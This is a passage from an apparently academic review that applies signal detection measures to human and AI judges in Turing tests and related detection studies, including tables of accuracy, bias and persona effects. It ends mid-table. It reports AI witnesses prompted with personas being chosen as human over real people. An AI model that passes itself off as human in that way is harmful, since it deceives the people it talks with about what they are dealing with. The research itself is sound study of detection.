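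| Judge | People called human (%) | AI witnesses called human (%) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, student readers | 58 | 61 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| First experiment, GPT-4 | 35 | 62 | −0.70 | 0.04 |
| Replication, student readers | 73 | 47 | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| Replication, GPT-4o | 92 | 75 | 0.73 | −1.04 |

In the study by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o separated humans from machines about as well as the student readers did, as measured by d'. It was right only 49 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the students, because it leaned much further towards "human" and 64 percent of the witnesses were AI. With equal numbers of humans and AIs and a neutral threshold, GPT-4o and the students would each have scored about 64 percent. The values of d' therefore do not support the study's conclusion, based on accuracy, that GPT-4o is less sensitive than people to the difference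 between humans and machines.

The earlier warning about c matters less here because GPT-4o and the students judged transcripts from the same collection. A different selection of chatbots would change c for both, so the difference between −1.04 and −0.27 must come mainly from the judges. Of the judges of humanness described so far, GPT-4o is closest to Boris in the invented example, who had some skill but wasted it by answering "human" nearly every time.

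GPT-4o's verdicts depended at least partly on what it read. It recognised ELIZA as a machine 84 percent of the time, so at most 16 percent of its verdicts can have been automatic "human" ones. Excluding those, c would still be about −0.9. GPT-4o called the TIKTOK witness, which ran on the same model, human 95 percent of the time, slightly more often than it did real people. It cited an informal tone and humour as signs of a person more often than the students did, and politeness and perfect grammar as signs of an AI. A witness told to be informal and make spelling mistakes would easily pass on those criteria.

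GPT-4o agreed with the students less than the students agreed with one another. Kappa was 0.27 between GPT-4o's verdicts and the students' majority verdicts, and 0.54 among the students. Some of this gap follows from GPT-4o's stronger lean toward "human". A judge that nearly always answers "human" will disagree with others about many AI witnesses, even if it ranks them in the same order by how human they seem.

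The two inverted tests used different models and different transcripts, so they don't show why GPT-4 had no lean and GPT-4o had a large one. But the difference rules out a fixed lean towards "human" that all language models share.

### Nine models that listened

Models that judge speech differ even more from one another. In *Human or Machine?*, nine models listened to 142 dialogues between two people and 144 between a person and a speech system, and judged whether the second speaker was human. The paper reports each model's accuracy on each kind of dialogue, which is enough to calculate d' and c.

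| Judge | People called human (%) | Machines called human (%) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 96 | 73 | 1.20 | −1.21 |
| Baichuan-Audio | 82 | 85 | −0.12 | −0.96 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 77 | 85 | −0.30 | −0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 78 | 76 | 0.06 | −0.75 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 68 | 57 | 0.28 | −0.32 |
| Gemma 3n | 46 | 56 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Voxtral Mini | 51 | 49 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 27 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
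| SeaLLMs-Audio | 11 | 15 | −0.19 | 1.12 |
| Human listeners | 70 | 16 | 1.51 | 0.22 |

Only GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro were clearly better than chance. There were so few dialogues that the true d' values for the other seven models could all be zero. A model's bias toward one answer may have little to do with the speaker. Baichuan-Audio called nearly everyone human and SeaLLMs-Audio called nearly everyone a machine, but neither could tell people from machines.

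GPT-4o Audio leaned about as far as the text version of GPT-4o, which suggests that the lean is a trait of that model family and does not depend on the transcripts. It was probably also one of the two best judges, although its overall accuracy was only 41 percent. That figure includes 144 dialogues that the researchers synthesised from written scripts, and GPT-4o Audio recognised only one of them as artificial. Ranked by accuracy alone, it would fall behind SeaLLMs-Audio, which had no detectable skill.

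The recordings contained usable evidence despite the poor results. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni to rate 18 qualities of speech, such as rhythm and emotional expression, and to combine the ratings into a verdict. Its accuracy rose from 42 to 96 percent, and its strong lean towards "human" disappeared. The test was easier because the model had trained on different dialogues from the same collection, but it was also right about 97 percent of the time on three outside collections. An untrained model may therefore lean towards "human" because it has not learned which features matter.

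### Choosing between two conversations

Newer models are much better judges of text. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) uses 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party Turing test in which one interrogator questioned a person and an AI at the same time. The judging model reads both conversations and must pick the one with the human witness. As with any forced choice, the score cannot show whether the model tends to answer "human".

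| Judge | Percent correct |
|---|---|
| GPTZero (witness's messages only) | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.2 |
| Original human interrogators | 54.6 |
| GPT-4 | 48.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9 |

Where Hager and colleagues tested a model at several reasoning settings, the table gives its best result. By the usual conversion, d' was 1.09 for Opus 4.6 and only 0.16 for the human interrogators. GPT-3.5 Turbo was well below chance, so it put the classes in the wrong order, as it had in the first inverted test. Extra reasoning had no consistent effect. Opus 4.6 scored almost the same without it, and Sonnet 4.6 did worse at the highest setting.

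The best models came out after the AI witnesses, which included GPT-4.5 and Llama, and part of their advantage may come from training on text those witnesses wrote. Hager and colleagues therefore cannot say whether a model would do as well at judging a witness as new as itself. They maintain a public leaderboard for later systems, but their own results stop at GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6.

The strongest models also did much worse when the AI's instructions gave it the persona of an introverted, laid-back student who was into internet culture. Opus 4.6 picked the right conversation 95.8 percent of the time without a persona, but only 59.0 percent with one. GPT-5.5 fell from 93.4 to 57.6 percent, and the human interrogators fell from 68.5 to 39.9 percent, which is below chance. Because these were forced choices, a lean towards "human" cannot explain any of the falls.

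The persona hardly reduced the accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector. GPTZero uses statistical patterns in the wording, such as how predictable each word is to a language model. An instruction to sound like a student can change a message's style without removing these patterns. But GPTZero picked the right conversation only 59 percent of the time when the AI was ELIZA, which does not produce text as a language model does, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time.

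Another statistical detector, DetectGPT, scored only 46 percent on the same pairs. It checks whether small changes to a text make it less probable. A similar method had scored 69 percent in the first inverted test, but Rathi and colleagues chose its threshold using the same transcripts on which they measured its accuracy.

Watt's original aim was to study how a machine ascribes minds, but GPTZero's success suggests that a program can separate people from machines very well without representing minds at all. A high score shows only that the judge found some usable difference between the two, and Hager and colleagues accept that this puts the test's validity in doubt.

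### Where a model's lean could come from

One possible source is the text a model learns from. According to Barkett and colleagues, Markowitz and Hancock thought that truth bias probably emerges from human language during this first stage of training. Most conversations in older text are between people, so the same stage could also make "human" the expected answer. Training text might explain the suspicion of denials as well, since people who deny wrongdoing in stories and news reports are often guilty.

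The text that the base model learned from cannot be the whole explanation. DeepSeek made V3 and R1 from the same base model, yet V3 called 55 percent of the hotel reviews truthful on average, and R1 called 79 percent truthful. The later training must have caused much of that difference.

Later training usually rewards answers that people like, which can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users too readily. Barkett and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains why some models accept nearly all truths and miss nearly all lies. But any strong lean towards answering "truthful" would produce that pattern, so it is not separate evidence of a cause. The user in these experiments also expressed no opinion for the model to agree with. Assistant training might instead discourage accusations, much as politeness does among people, but Gemini accused most of the people who denied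 cheating, which counts against this idea.

The wording of the prompt has the best experimental support, because researchers changed it while keeping the model and the statements the same. Its effects ranged from 37.5 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56 points for the choice of theory. Suspicion has a much weaker effect on people. According to Levine, they still lean towards belief after experimenters make them suspicious.

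Models may also prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. All three of Barkett and colleagues' prompts mentioned lying before truth, so a preference for the last option could explain the leans towards "truthful", but a preference for the first could not. Neither preference can explain why the same model changed its answers from one prompt to the next, because the order stayed the same. In the first inverted test, the required format listed "Human" before "AI", and GPT-4 showed no lean. Running each test twice, with the options in opposite orders, would be a simple way to check for this effect.

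The way a model produces its answer can exaggerate a small preference. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the experimenter sets how much chance affects the choice. Rathi and colleagues set this to zero for GPT-4o, so it always gave the answer it rated as more probable. At that setting, a model that rates "human" at 55 percent for every transcript will answer "human" every time, just as a model that is nearly certain would. People's answers vary more from one occasion to the next, so a c of −1.04 in a model need not reflect a stronger preference than a c of −0.27 in people.

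Different processes can therefore produce the same negative c. People may lean towards "honest" because they have mostly met honest people or because an accusation is rude. A model can produce the same value because it tends to choose the last option, or because it checked the facts and ignored the writer's sincerity. None of these processes necessarily affects judgements of humanness.

The little evidence from within one family of models does not suggest that a lean toward judging messages honest goes with a lean toward judging witnesses human. A version of GPT-4 was among the models that called 67 to 99 percent of messages honest, while GPT-4 called only 48 percent of witnesses human. The versions, prompts and texts differed, so this is not a proper test. A better test would give the same model both tasks with equally worded prompts, get it to call fewer messages honest, and measure whether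 it also called fewer witnesses human.

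## Can a lean towards "human" make an AI seem more human than people?

A lean towards "human" makes a judge accept both more AI witnesses and more people, so it poorly explains why judges sometimes accept an AI more often than they accept real people. This happened in the displaced experiments with the AI witnesses that passed 84 and 78 percent of the time. A lean can produce that result only if people vary more than the AI does. AI systems have also beaten people in a test where a lean should have no effect.

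Suppose that a judge's impressions of people and of an AI form bell curves of the same width. The two pass rates are then

people's pass rate = Φ((P − t) / s)

AI's pass rate = Φ((A − t) / s)

P is how human people seem on average, A is how human the AI seems on average, s is the standard deviation of the impressions, and t is the judge's threshold. Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the standard bell curve into the proportion of the curve to its left. A more lenient judge has a lower t, which raises both rates. But whatever the threshold, the AI's rate can be higher than the human rate only if A is greater than P. Extreme leniency brings both rates close to 100 percent and shrinks the gap between them, but never reverses it.

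### When people vary more than the AI

Equal widths are doubtful in a Turing test because the human witnesses are many different people, some talkative and some curt, whereas an AI witness is a single model that follows the same prompt in every game. If people vary more in how human they seem, a lenient judge can accept the AI as human more often than real people, even though people seem more human on average.

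Suppose that people average 1 on the judge's scale with a standard deviation of 2, and that the AI averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Judge's threshold | People called human (%) | AI called human (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 7 |
| 1 | 50 | 31 |
| 0 | 69 | 69 |
| −1 | 84 | 93 |
| −2 | 93 | 99 |

A judge with a threshold of −1 rejects only witnesses who seem very unlike a person. Some people fall below that threshold, but the AI rarely does, because the impressions it gives cluster around 0.5. The usual formula therefore gives this judge a d' of −0.5, as if the judge mistook people for AIs and AIs for people. Yet if the same judge compared one person with one AI, the person would seem more human about 59 percent of the time.

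In such a case, a lean towards "human" could be the cause, because a stricter judge would accept people more often than the AI. This would also show in the AI's pass rate. If people seem at least as human as the AI on average, the AI can be judged human more often than they are only when the judge's threshold is below the AI's average, so the AI must pass more than half the time.

The pass rates also give a minimum for how much more people would have to vary than the AI. If people seem at least as human as the AI on average, their standard deviation must be at least z(AI's pass rate) / z(people's pass rate) times the AI's. For the TIKTOK witness in the replication, which passed 84 percent of the time against 73 percent for people, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.61, or about 1.6. A difference that large is quite possible, so the negative sensitivity for TIKTOK does not prove that readers found it more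 human than people on average. For the best GPT-4 witness in the first experiment, the ratio is about 3.7, which is harder to believe.

### Comparing two witnesses directly

A forced choice removes this uncertainty. The judge picks whichever witness seems more human, so no threshold is involved. If both sets of impressions form bell curves, the AI wins with a probability of

Φ((A − P) / √(a² + p²))

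where a and p are the standard deviations of the AI and of people. The standard deviations appear only below the line. They can bring the AI's win rate closer to 50 percent but cannot push it across, so the AI wins most comparisons only if it seems more human on average. In the example above, it wins 41 percent.

The formula assumes that judges compare the witnesses. A judge might instead decide about each one separately, pick the one that passes, and guess if both pass or both fail. The AI's win rate would then be 50 percent plus half the difference between the two pass rates. With a threshold of −1, the AI in the example would win about 55 percent of the time. A forced choice therefore fully prevents a lean towards "human" from favoring the AI only when judges compare the witnesses. When they don't, the AI can gain only a small advantage unless people vary enormously.

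### The three-party test

Jones and Bergen (2026) used Turing's arrangement of one interrogator and two witnesses in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released the main result in March 2025 as a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The version published in the journal *PNAS* in May 2026 also includes a longer test with a newer model.

The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as a human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. Participants received no feedback between rounds. The 1,023 rounds had a median length of eight messages.

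Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 with two prompts each. In one, they told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it useful background, such as recent news. The other, the persona prompt, added instructions to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona served as weak opponents.

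| AI witness | Chosen over the person, students (%) | Chosen over the person, Prolific (%) | Overall (%) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | −0.87 |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26 | 47 | 38 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28 | 42 | 36 | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17 | 25 | 21 | 1.14 |

The last column converts the overall results into sensitivity. Interrogators chose the real person in 27 percent of games against GPT-4.5 with the persona, so

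d' = √2 × z(0.27) = 1.414 × (−0.613) = −0.87

The factor √2 is needed because a judge who compares two witnesses has more evidence than a judge who sees only one, and so scores higher with the same sensitivity.

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of 254 games. If the games were independent, its true win rate would probably be between 67 and 78 percent, well above half. A lean towards "human" could not plausibly have produced this result if judges decided about each witness separately. GPT-4.5's pass rate would have had to exceed people's by 46 percentage points. For that to happen without GPT-4.5 really seeming more human on average, people would have had to vary nearly 30 times as much as GPT-4.5 in how human they seemed.

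The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, which is further evidence against a lean towards "human". The interrogators did not know which prompt the model had, so they must have responded to something that the persona changed in the messages.

Five minutes might be too short to expose a machine, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 people from Prolific and 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the person in 59 percent of games, Llama 3.1 in 56 percent and ELIZA in 17 percent. GPT-5's advantage over people was only marginally significant, with a d' of about −0.32. It may have been smaller than GPT-4.5's because interrogators had more time or because the persona suited GPT-5 less well. Llama 3.1's results give little support to time alone as the explanation, since its overall win rate was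 56 percent in both tests, although the shorter one included students.

### How a machine can seem more human than a person

Jones and Bergen explain the result by the way interrogators judge a witness, which is to compare it with their own ideas of a person and of an AI. A machine can fit their idea of a person better than many real people do. People also vary in how well they fit it, so a machine only has to seem more human than most of the people it competes against. The human witnesses may have been at a disadvantage because nobody gave them a character to play. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had pretended to be a 19-year-old who used slang.

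Even ELIZA won some games because interrogators thought an AI would not be so rude. Bergen told UC San Diego that the successful models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by displaying knowledge. One of the more accurate reasons for choosing a witness was that it did not know something an AI should know. But the most common kind of reason concerned linguistic style, which a prompt can easily change.

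The lens model, which Hartwig and Bond used to study lie detection, makes this explanation more precise. Judges use a valid cue in the right direction and a reversed cue in the wrong direction, and they may also use an irrelevant cue, which is equally common in both classes.

If judges rely mostly on reversed cues, the match in the lens model is negative, and so is accuracy. If the match were −0.5 instead of the 0.93 Hartwig and Bond estimated, and the other two parts of their formula stayed the same, accuracy would be −0.11, which is worse than chance. A more neutral threshold would not help such judges, because they misread what the cues mean.

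### Profiles that people took for human

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) first showed experimentally that AI text could seem more human than human text by exploiting such mistakes. In six experiments, 4,600 people read online profiles of Airbnb hosts, freelance workers and people looking for a date. In the main experiments, people had written half of the profiles, and versions of GPT-2 or GPT-3 trained on real profiles had written the rest.

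Readers correctly identified the source of 50 to 52 percent of the profiles in the main experiments. Neither a bonus for doing well nor feedback after each profile improved their accuracy. They rated 53.8 percent of profiles as likely or definitely human, which Jakesch and colleagues compare to the truth default. With an accuracy of 51.7 percent, that gives a d' of 0.09 and a c of about −0.10. This lean towards "human" is small, but it could have been larger if readers had been forced to choose, because Jakesch and colleagues counted "not sure" as suspicion.

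The texts did contain some usable evidence. Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,300 other people to mark profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking who had written them. A simple rule that classified a profile as AI-written if at least a third of its raters found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8 percent of the time. Readers correctly treated both features as signs of AI writing, but they also relied on other cues that misled them. The table shows how the odds changed when a profile had more of a given feature.

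| Feature | Odds that readers suspected AI | Odds that AI had written it | Type of cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | +8% | +47% | valid |
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% | valid |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% | reversed |
| Long words | +3% | −22% | reversed |
| Unusual word pairs | +4% | −33% | reversed |

Readers also took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but these cues were irrelevant because they were about as common in the AI profiles. An irrelevant cue does not by itself make readers score below chance, but it can become a reversed cue if an AI system uses it more than people do.

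Jakesch and colleagues tested this by training programs to predict which profiles readers would judge human. They generated many new AI profiles and kept those that the programs rated in the top fifth. In three further experiments with 200 participants each, readers judged 65.7 percent of these selected profiles human, compared with 51.7 percent of real people's profiles and 51.6 percent of ordinary AI profiles. For the selected profiles, that gives

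d' = z(0.517) − z(0.657) = 0.04 − 0.40 = −0.36

Readers saw one profile at a time, so the exception for unequal variation could in principle apply, but human profiles would have had to vary more than nine times as much as the selected AI profiles. The same models wrote both the selected and the ordinary AI profiles. Selecting profiles for how human they would seem to readers raised the pass rate by 14 points, and readers had no way to know which profiles had been selected.

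A persona prompt may work in much the same way. Typing mistakes and slang can be good signs that a witness is human when only people use them. But an AI prompted to use them may do so more than the typical human witness, and a judge who trusts these cues will then choose the AI more often than the person.

### Later evidence of misleading cues

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are now old, and Jakesch and colleagues expected the cues to change. Later studies have found similar mistakes with newer systems, though not always scores below chance. In *A moral Turing test*, readers still relied on first-person language when deciding whether a person or an AI had written a moral judgement. But they detected the AI's judgements more often than chance, even after the researchers had tried to make those judgements sound more human.

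People can also misread behaviour that contains no text. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* gave 647 raters pairs of decisions from economic games, one by a person and one by a language model. In a game that required players to coordinate, raters identified the AI's decision less than half the time. In most of the other games they were no better than chance. Once they could also read the written reasons for each decision, they did better than chance in every game except the coordination game. This improvement is expected when at least some of the cues are valid.

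A more recent example from conversation is a live test in Finland. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do poorly in Finnish, because models learn from less Finnish text than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written standard. The model wrote its own role prompt, and the experimenters told it to match the length of the human witness's answers. Each judge saw a person's answer and the model's answer to every question.

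At the end of the 36 games, 17 judges had identified the person, 16 had chosen the model and three were too unsure to count. This shows that the judges were not very good, but 36 games are too few to show that they were at chance. Judges also gave reasons for their verdicts during the games. In the 58 rounds that they judged by language style, the share of wrong verdicts was 35 percentage points higher than the share of right ones. Colloquial Finnish was the most common criterion. When judges looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, the share of right verdicts was 14 points higher than the share of wrong ones.

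These figures come from explanations sorted by hand, and the two researchers at first agreed only moderately on how to sort them. Judges may also have relied on style because the answers gave them no better evidence. But colloquial language would mislead people once a model has learned to imitate it.

### People using out-of-date cues

Zhao and colleagues compared the features that distinguished human from AI text with the features judges used. People became much worse at telling human from AI explanations of a story when GPT-5 rather than GPT-4 wrote the AI ones. But a simple statistical model trained on features of the explanations became only slightly less accurate at telling them apart, falling from 98 to 92.5 percent.

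GPT-4's explanations were longer than people's, and readers correctly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's were about as long as people's but had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Readers still gave weight to length and made little use of the newer signs. When asked to find the AI's explanation, people who often used chatbots relied more on punctuation and typing errors and did better. Experience may have taught them better cues, though frequent users could differ from other people in other ways.

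Zhao and colleagues also gave the task to the models themselves. Their d' values aren't corrected for forced choice, so the table shows them divided by √2 to make them comparable with the d' of −0.87 in the three-party test.

| Judge and AI writer | d' when looking for the AI | d' when looking for the human |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4, GPT-4 | 0.56 | −0.78 |
| People, GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
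| GPT-5, GPT-5 | 1.48 | 1.42 |

GPT-4 did worse than chance only when Zhao and colleagues asked it to find the human. Length was the most useful cue in both tasks, but GPT-4 tended to pick the longer explanation in each, which was correct when they asked for the AI and wrong when they asked for the human. The same mistake could help to explain why GPT-4 had the witnesses the wrong way round in the first inverted Turing test, although those texts were conversations and the question was different.

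Before the correction, GPT-5's d' was about 2 in both tasks, well above people's. It associated punctuation and repetition with AI and typing errors with people. However, all the AI explanations it judged came from GPT-5, so the result does not show that it would recognise other systems as easily. None came from a model with a persona, and a persona might have removed some of these cues or added misleading ones.

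A lean towards "human" cannot explain any of these scores. Zhao and colleagues report a c of −0.72 for GPT-4 when it looked for the AI, but this means only that GPT-4 picked the first explanation too often, whoever had written it.

### Evidence that models contain but do not use

Laubrock looked inside models to find out whether bad judgements of authorship come from missing information. The study compared six base models, which had only learned to predict text, with their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters, all in German.

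Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell human from AI text using only a model's internal activity while it processed the prompt. If a probe succeeds on texts it has not seen, the model's activity must contain information about who wrote them. Laubrock then asked each model directly and measured how much more probability it gave to one answer than the other.

| Texts | Probes, median d' | Base models' answers, range of d' | Post-trained models' answers, range of d' |
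|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper articles | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes found information in the models that their answers barely reflected or even reversed. This does not show that a model can use the information itself. On the chat messages, a classifier that only counted words did even better than the typical probe, with a d' of 1.73, so the differences the models missed were mostly in ordinary vocabulary and style.

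A lean and a reversed cue can occur together. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model and text, the model gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts. Those answers alone show little beyond an extreme lean. The probabilities behind them show that several models also rated AI texts as more human than human ones, an error that changing the threshold would not correct.

On average, post-training lowered d' by 0.34, with a plausible range of 0.11 to 0.56. d' fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version, but the size of the effect varied considerably with the model, the texts and the wording of the question. One model, OLMo 2, got slightly better at judging chat messages. Post-training also helped several models judge whether statements containing "not" were true, so it does not make models worse at judgement in general. Laubrock found thousands of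 true-or-false questions in the training data of two models, but no examples of judging whether a person or an AI had written a text.

Most of the post-trained models treated long words, adjectives and nouns in the chat messages as signs of AI. But the students' messages contained more long words and adjectives than the AI messages, which imitated a private group chat. The models' use of these cues would suit the formal style of older chatbots. For four of the post-trained models, the match between their use of the cues and the cues' real meaning was between −0.49 and −0.61. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing, as people may have done with the length of GPT-4's answers, but could not test this directly.

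If the models' only problem had been a wrong idea of AI text, correctly labelled examples should have helped. Placing two examples before each text hardly helped, but sixteen reliably improved the answers in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. The post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons. With 16 examples, for instance, the base version of Gemma 3 4B reached a d' of 0.48 on the chat messages, while the post-trained version remained at −0.27.

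Laubrock then deliberately created a reversed cue by training the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 authorship judgements of news articles. With correct labels, the model had a d' of 2.18 on the newspaper articles from the earlier tests and 1.39 on the textbook summaries. On the chat messages it scored −0.58, worse than the −0.21 of a model trained with random labels. Some features that distinguished AI from human news had the opposite meaning in chat, but the model still interpreted them as it had learned to for news.

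This is the clearest evidence that a judge can score below chance by applying cues that are valid elsewhere. But it comes from one small model, and the training did not reproduce the harm from the developers' own post-training. Laubrock also cannot share the German texts, so other researchers cannot fully check the authorship results.

A pilot study suggests that larger commercial models may have a different main problem. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI chat messages, yet they called at most 7 and 14 percent of their own messages AI, respectively. Their confidence ratings were more accurate than their verdicts. Depending on the prompt, Opus 4.6 rated a random AI message as more AI-like than a random human one 69 to 90 percent of the time, equivalent to a d' of 0.70 to 1.81. It could therefore tell the messages apart fairly well but required too much evidence before answering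 "AI". Unlike in the other cases, a lower threshold for that answer would have corrected many of the mistakes.

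## What a judge should assume about the share of AI witnesses

A judge's threshold for answering "human" should depend on how common AI witnesses are and on which mistake does more harm. The judge's prior is the share of AI witnesses they expect before reading a transcript. A judge should lean towards "human" when there is good reason to expect a human witness, so a negative c does not by itself show that a judge is credulous. The lean is a bias, in the sense of an error, only to the extent that it goes beyond what the prior and the harm done by each mistake justify.

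### The ideal threshold

The likelihood ratio of a transcript compares how often people and AIs produce one like it. A ratio of 3 means that human witnesses do so three times as often as AI witnesses. Bayes' rule combines this evidence with the prior:

odds that the witness is human = (share of people / share of AIs) × likelihood ratio

If accepting an AI and rejecting a person are equally bad, the judge should answer "human" whenever these odds are better than even. If accepting an AI is twice as bad, the odds should be better than two to one. In general, the judge should answer "human" when

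likelihood ratio > (share of AIs / share of people) × (cost of accepting an AI / cost of rejecting a person)

Call the right-hand side R. If the two bell curves are equally wide, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is zero where they cross and rises by d' with every standard deviation towards "human". The best threshold is therefore at

ideal c = ln(R) / d'

The table shows this for a judge with a d' of 0.7, about the same as the student readers in the 2025 replication, when both mistakes are equally bad.

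| People among the witnesses | Ideal c | People accepted (%) | AIs accepted (%) | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.82 | 32 | 12 | 68 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 64 | 36 | 64 |
| 80% | −1.98 | 99 | 95 | 80 |

The ideal thresholds are extreme because d' is small. When a transcript gives little evidence of who wrote it, the judge should rely mostly on the prior. If 80 percent of witnesses are people, the ideal judge answers "human" almost every time and scores barely better than someone who never reads the transcripts. A judge with a d' of 2 would need a c of only −0.69 for the same mix.

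A difference in harm between the two kinds of error can cancel out a prior. Suppose a moderator knows that 80 percent of accounts belong to people but thinks letting in an AI does four times as much harm as turning away a person. Then R is 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the moderator should not lean either way.

In the replication, 36 percent of the witnesses were people, so the readers' c should have been about 0.8. It was −0.27. By this standard they were much too ready to answer "human", and they were right 60 percent of the time when a judge with their skill could have reached about 68 percent. (Both ideal figures are rough, since they treat ELIZA and the best GPT-4o witness as part of one bell curve.)

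But the readers had little chance of knowing the share of AI witnesses. The instructions that Rathi and colleagues published with the first experiment did not state it, and readers in the replication received no feedback that could have helped them learn it. With so little information, half is a natural guess.

The readers' threshold, as measured by c, would have been ideal if they had expected 55 percent of the witnesses to be people and thought both mistakes equally bad. It would also have been ideal if they had expected half to be people and thought it 1.2 times as bad to reject a person as to accept an AI. Neither set of assumptions would be unreasonable. GPT-4o leaned much further toward judging witnesses human, with a c of −1.04, which would have been ideal if 68 percent of the witnesses had been people.

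The same calculation for the typical judge of lies gives 51 percent honest statements. Lies are rare in ordinary conversation, so someone who consistently applied everyday expectations in the laboratory would have leaned much further towards "honest" than people do.

### Rankings that change with the mix

The Park-Levine calculation, with people and AIs in place of truths and lies, can also be applied to the replication's results to estimate how the same judges would have scored with other mixes of people and AIs, if their habits had stayed the same. The last column gives the score of someone who ignores the transcripts and always gives the answer that is correct more often.

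| People among the witnesses | Student readers | Interrogators | GPT-4o | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.0 | 61.1 | 31.7 | 90 |
| 36% (actual) | 60.2 | 64.0 | 49.1 | 64 |
| 50% | 63.0 | 65.5 | 58.5 | 50 |
| 60% | 65.0 | 66.6 | 65.2 | 60 |
| 80% | 69.0 | 68.8 | 78.6 | 80 |
| 90% | 71.0 | 69.9 | 85.3 | 90 |

GPT-4o becomes more accurate than the readers once about 60 percent of the witnesses are people, and more accurate than the interrogators at about 63 percent. With 80 percent people, GPT-4o would have been almost ten points ahead if all the judges had kept the habits that Rathi and colleagues observed. The ranking mostly depends on which judge's threshold for calling a witness human suits the share of people among the witnesses.

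None of these scores is impressive compared with the last column. In the replication, someone who always answered "AI" would have done as well as the students who questioned the witnesses.

### When fakes become more common

Judges may change their habits when the share of AI witnesses changes. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, tested a similar question with real and fabricated speeches instead of conversations. They showed 1,006 people 20 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden and asked whether each was fabricated. Some participants saw 4 fabricated speeches and others saw 16. Participants were not told the number in advance and got no feedback on their answers during the experiment.

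Participants who saw 16 fabricated speeches were more willing to accept both real and fabricated speeches as real than those who saw 4. They were right about real speeches 7.2 percentage points more often and about fabricated ones 5.8 points less often. An ideal judge who noticed that most of the speeches were fabricated would instead have answered "fabricated" more readily.

They may have assumed that about half of the speeches were real, and accepted the more convincing fakes to keep their answers balanced. Or a good fake may look more authentic beside several bad ones. If readers of Turing test transcripts behave the same way, the recalculated scores are off by several points, and the more common AI witnesses become, the more readily people will accept them.

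Feedback might prevent this. Players in the public Turing test game got feedback after every round, so they could come to expect AIs. Security checks have a related problem, the low-prevalence effect, in which screeners are more likely to miss a fake ID when fakes are rare. One suspected cause is that screeners shift their threshold for calling an ID fake. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues examined this in *You shall not pass* (2020) by varying how often the ID belonged to someone else and whether participants received feedback after every decision, only after mistakes, or not at all.

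If accepting a fake ID and questioning a real one were equally harmful, a screener who let more doubtful IDs through when fakes are rare would be following the ideal rule. But missing a fake can do far more harm than taking a second look at a real ID, so the screener should keep a high threshold for accepting IDs even when fakes are rare.

### Telling a language model the share

Another way to give judges a prior is to state it. In their trivia-game experiment, Street and colleagues told people whether most players were honest but not the exact share, so nobody can say whether people adjusted by the right amount.

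Laubrock did state a share to six language models and their post-trained versions. The prompt said that AI had written 20, 50 or 80 percent of the texts in the study. An ideal judge would start with odds of 1 to 4 that a text is AI-written if told 20 percent, and 4 to 1 if told 80 percent. This makes the judge's odds differ by a factor of 16 for any text, or ln 16 (2.77) on the logarithmic scale that Laubrock used. The table compares this difference with how far the models' own odds moved.

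| Judge | Average shift (log-odds) | Odds of "AI" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge | 2.77 | 16 |
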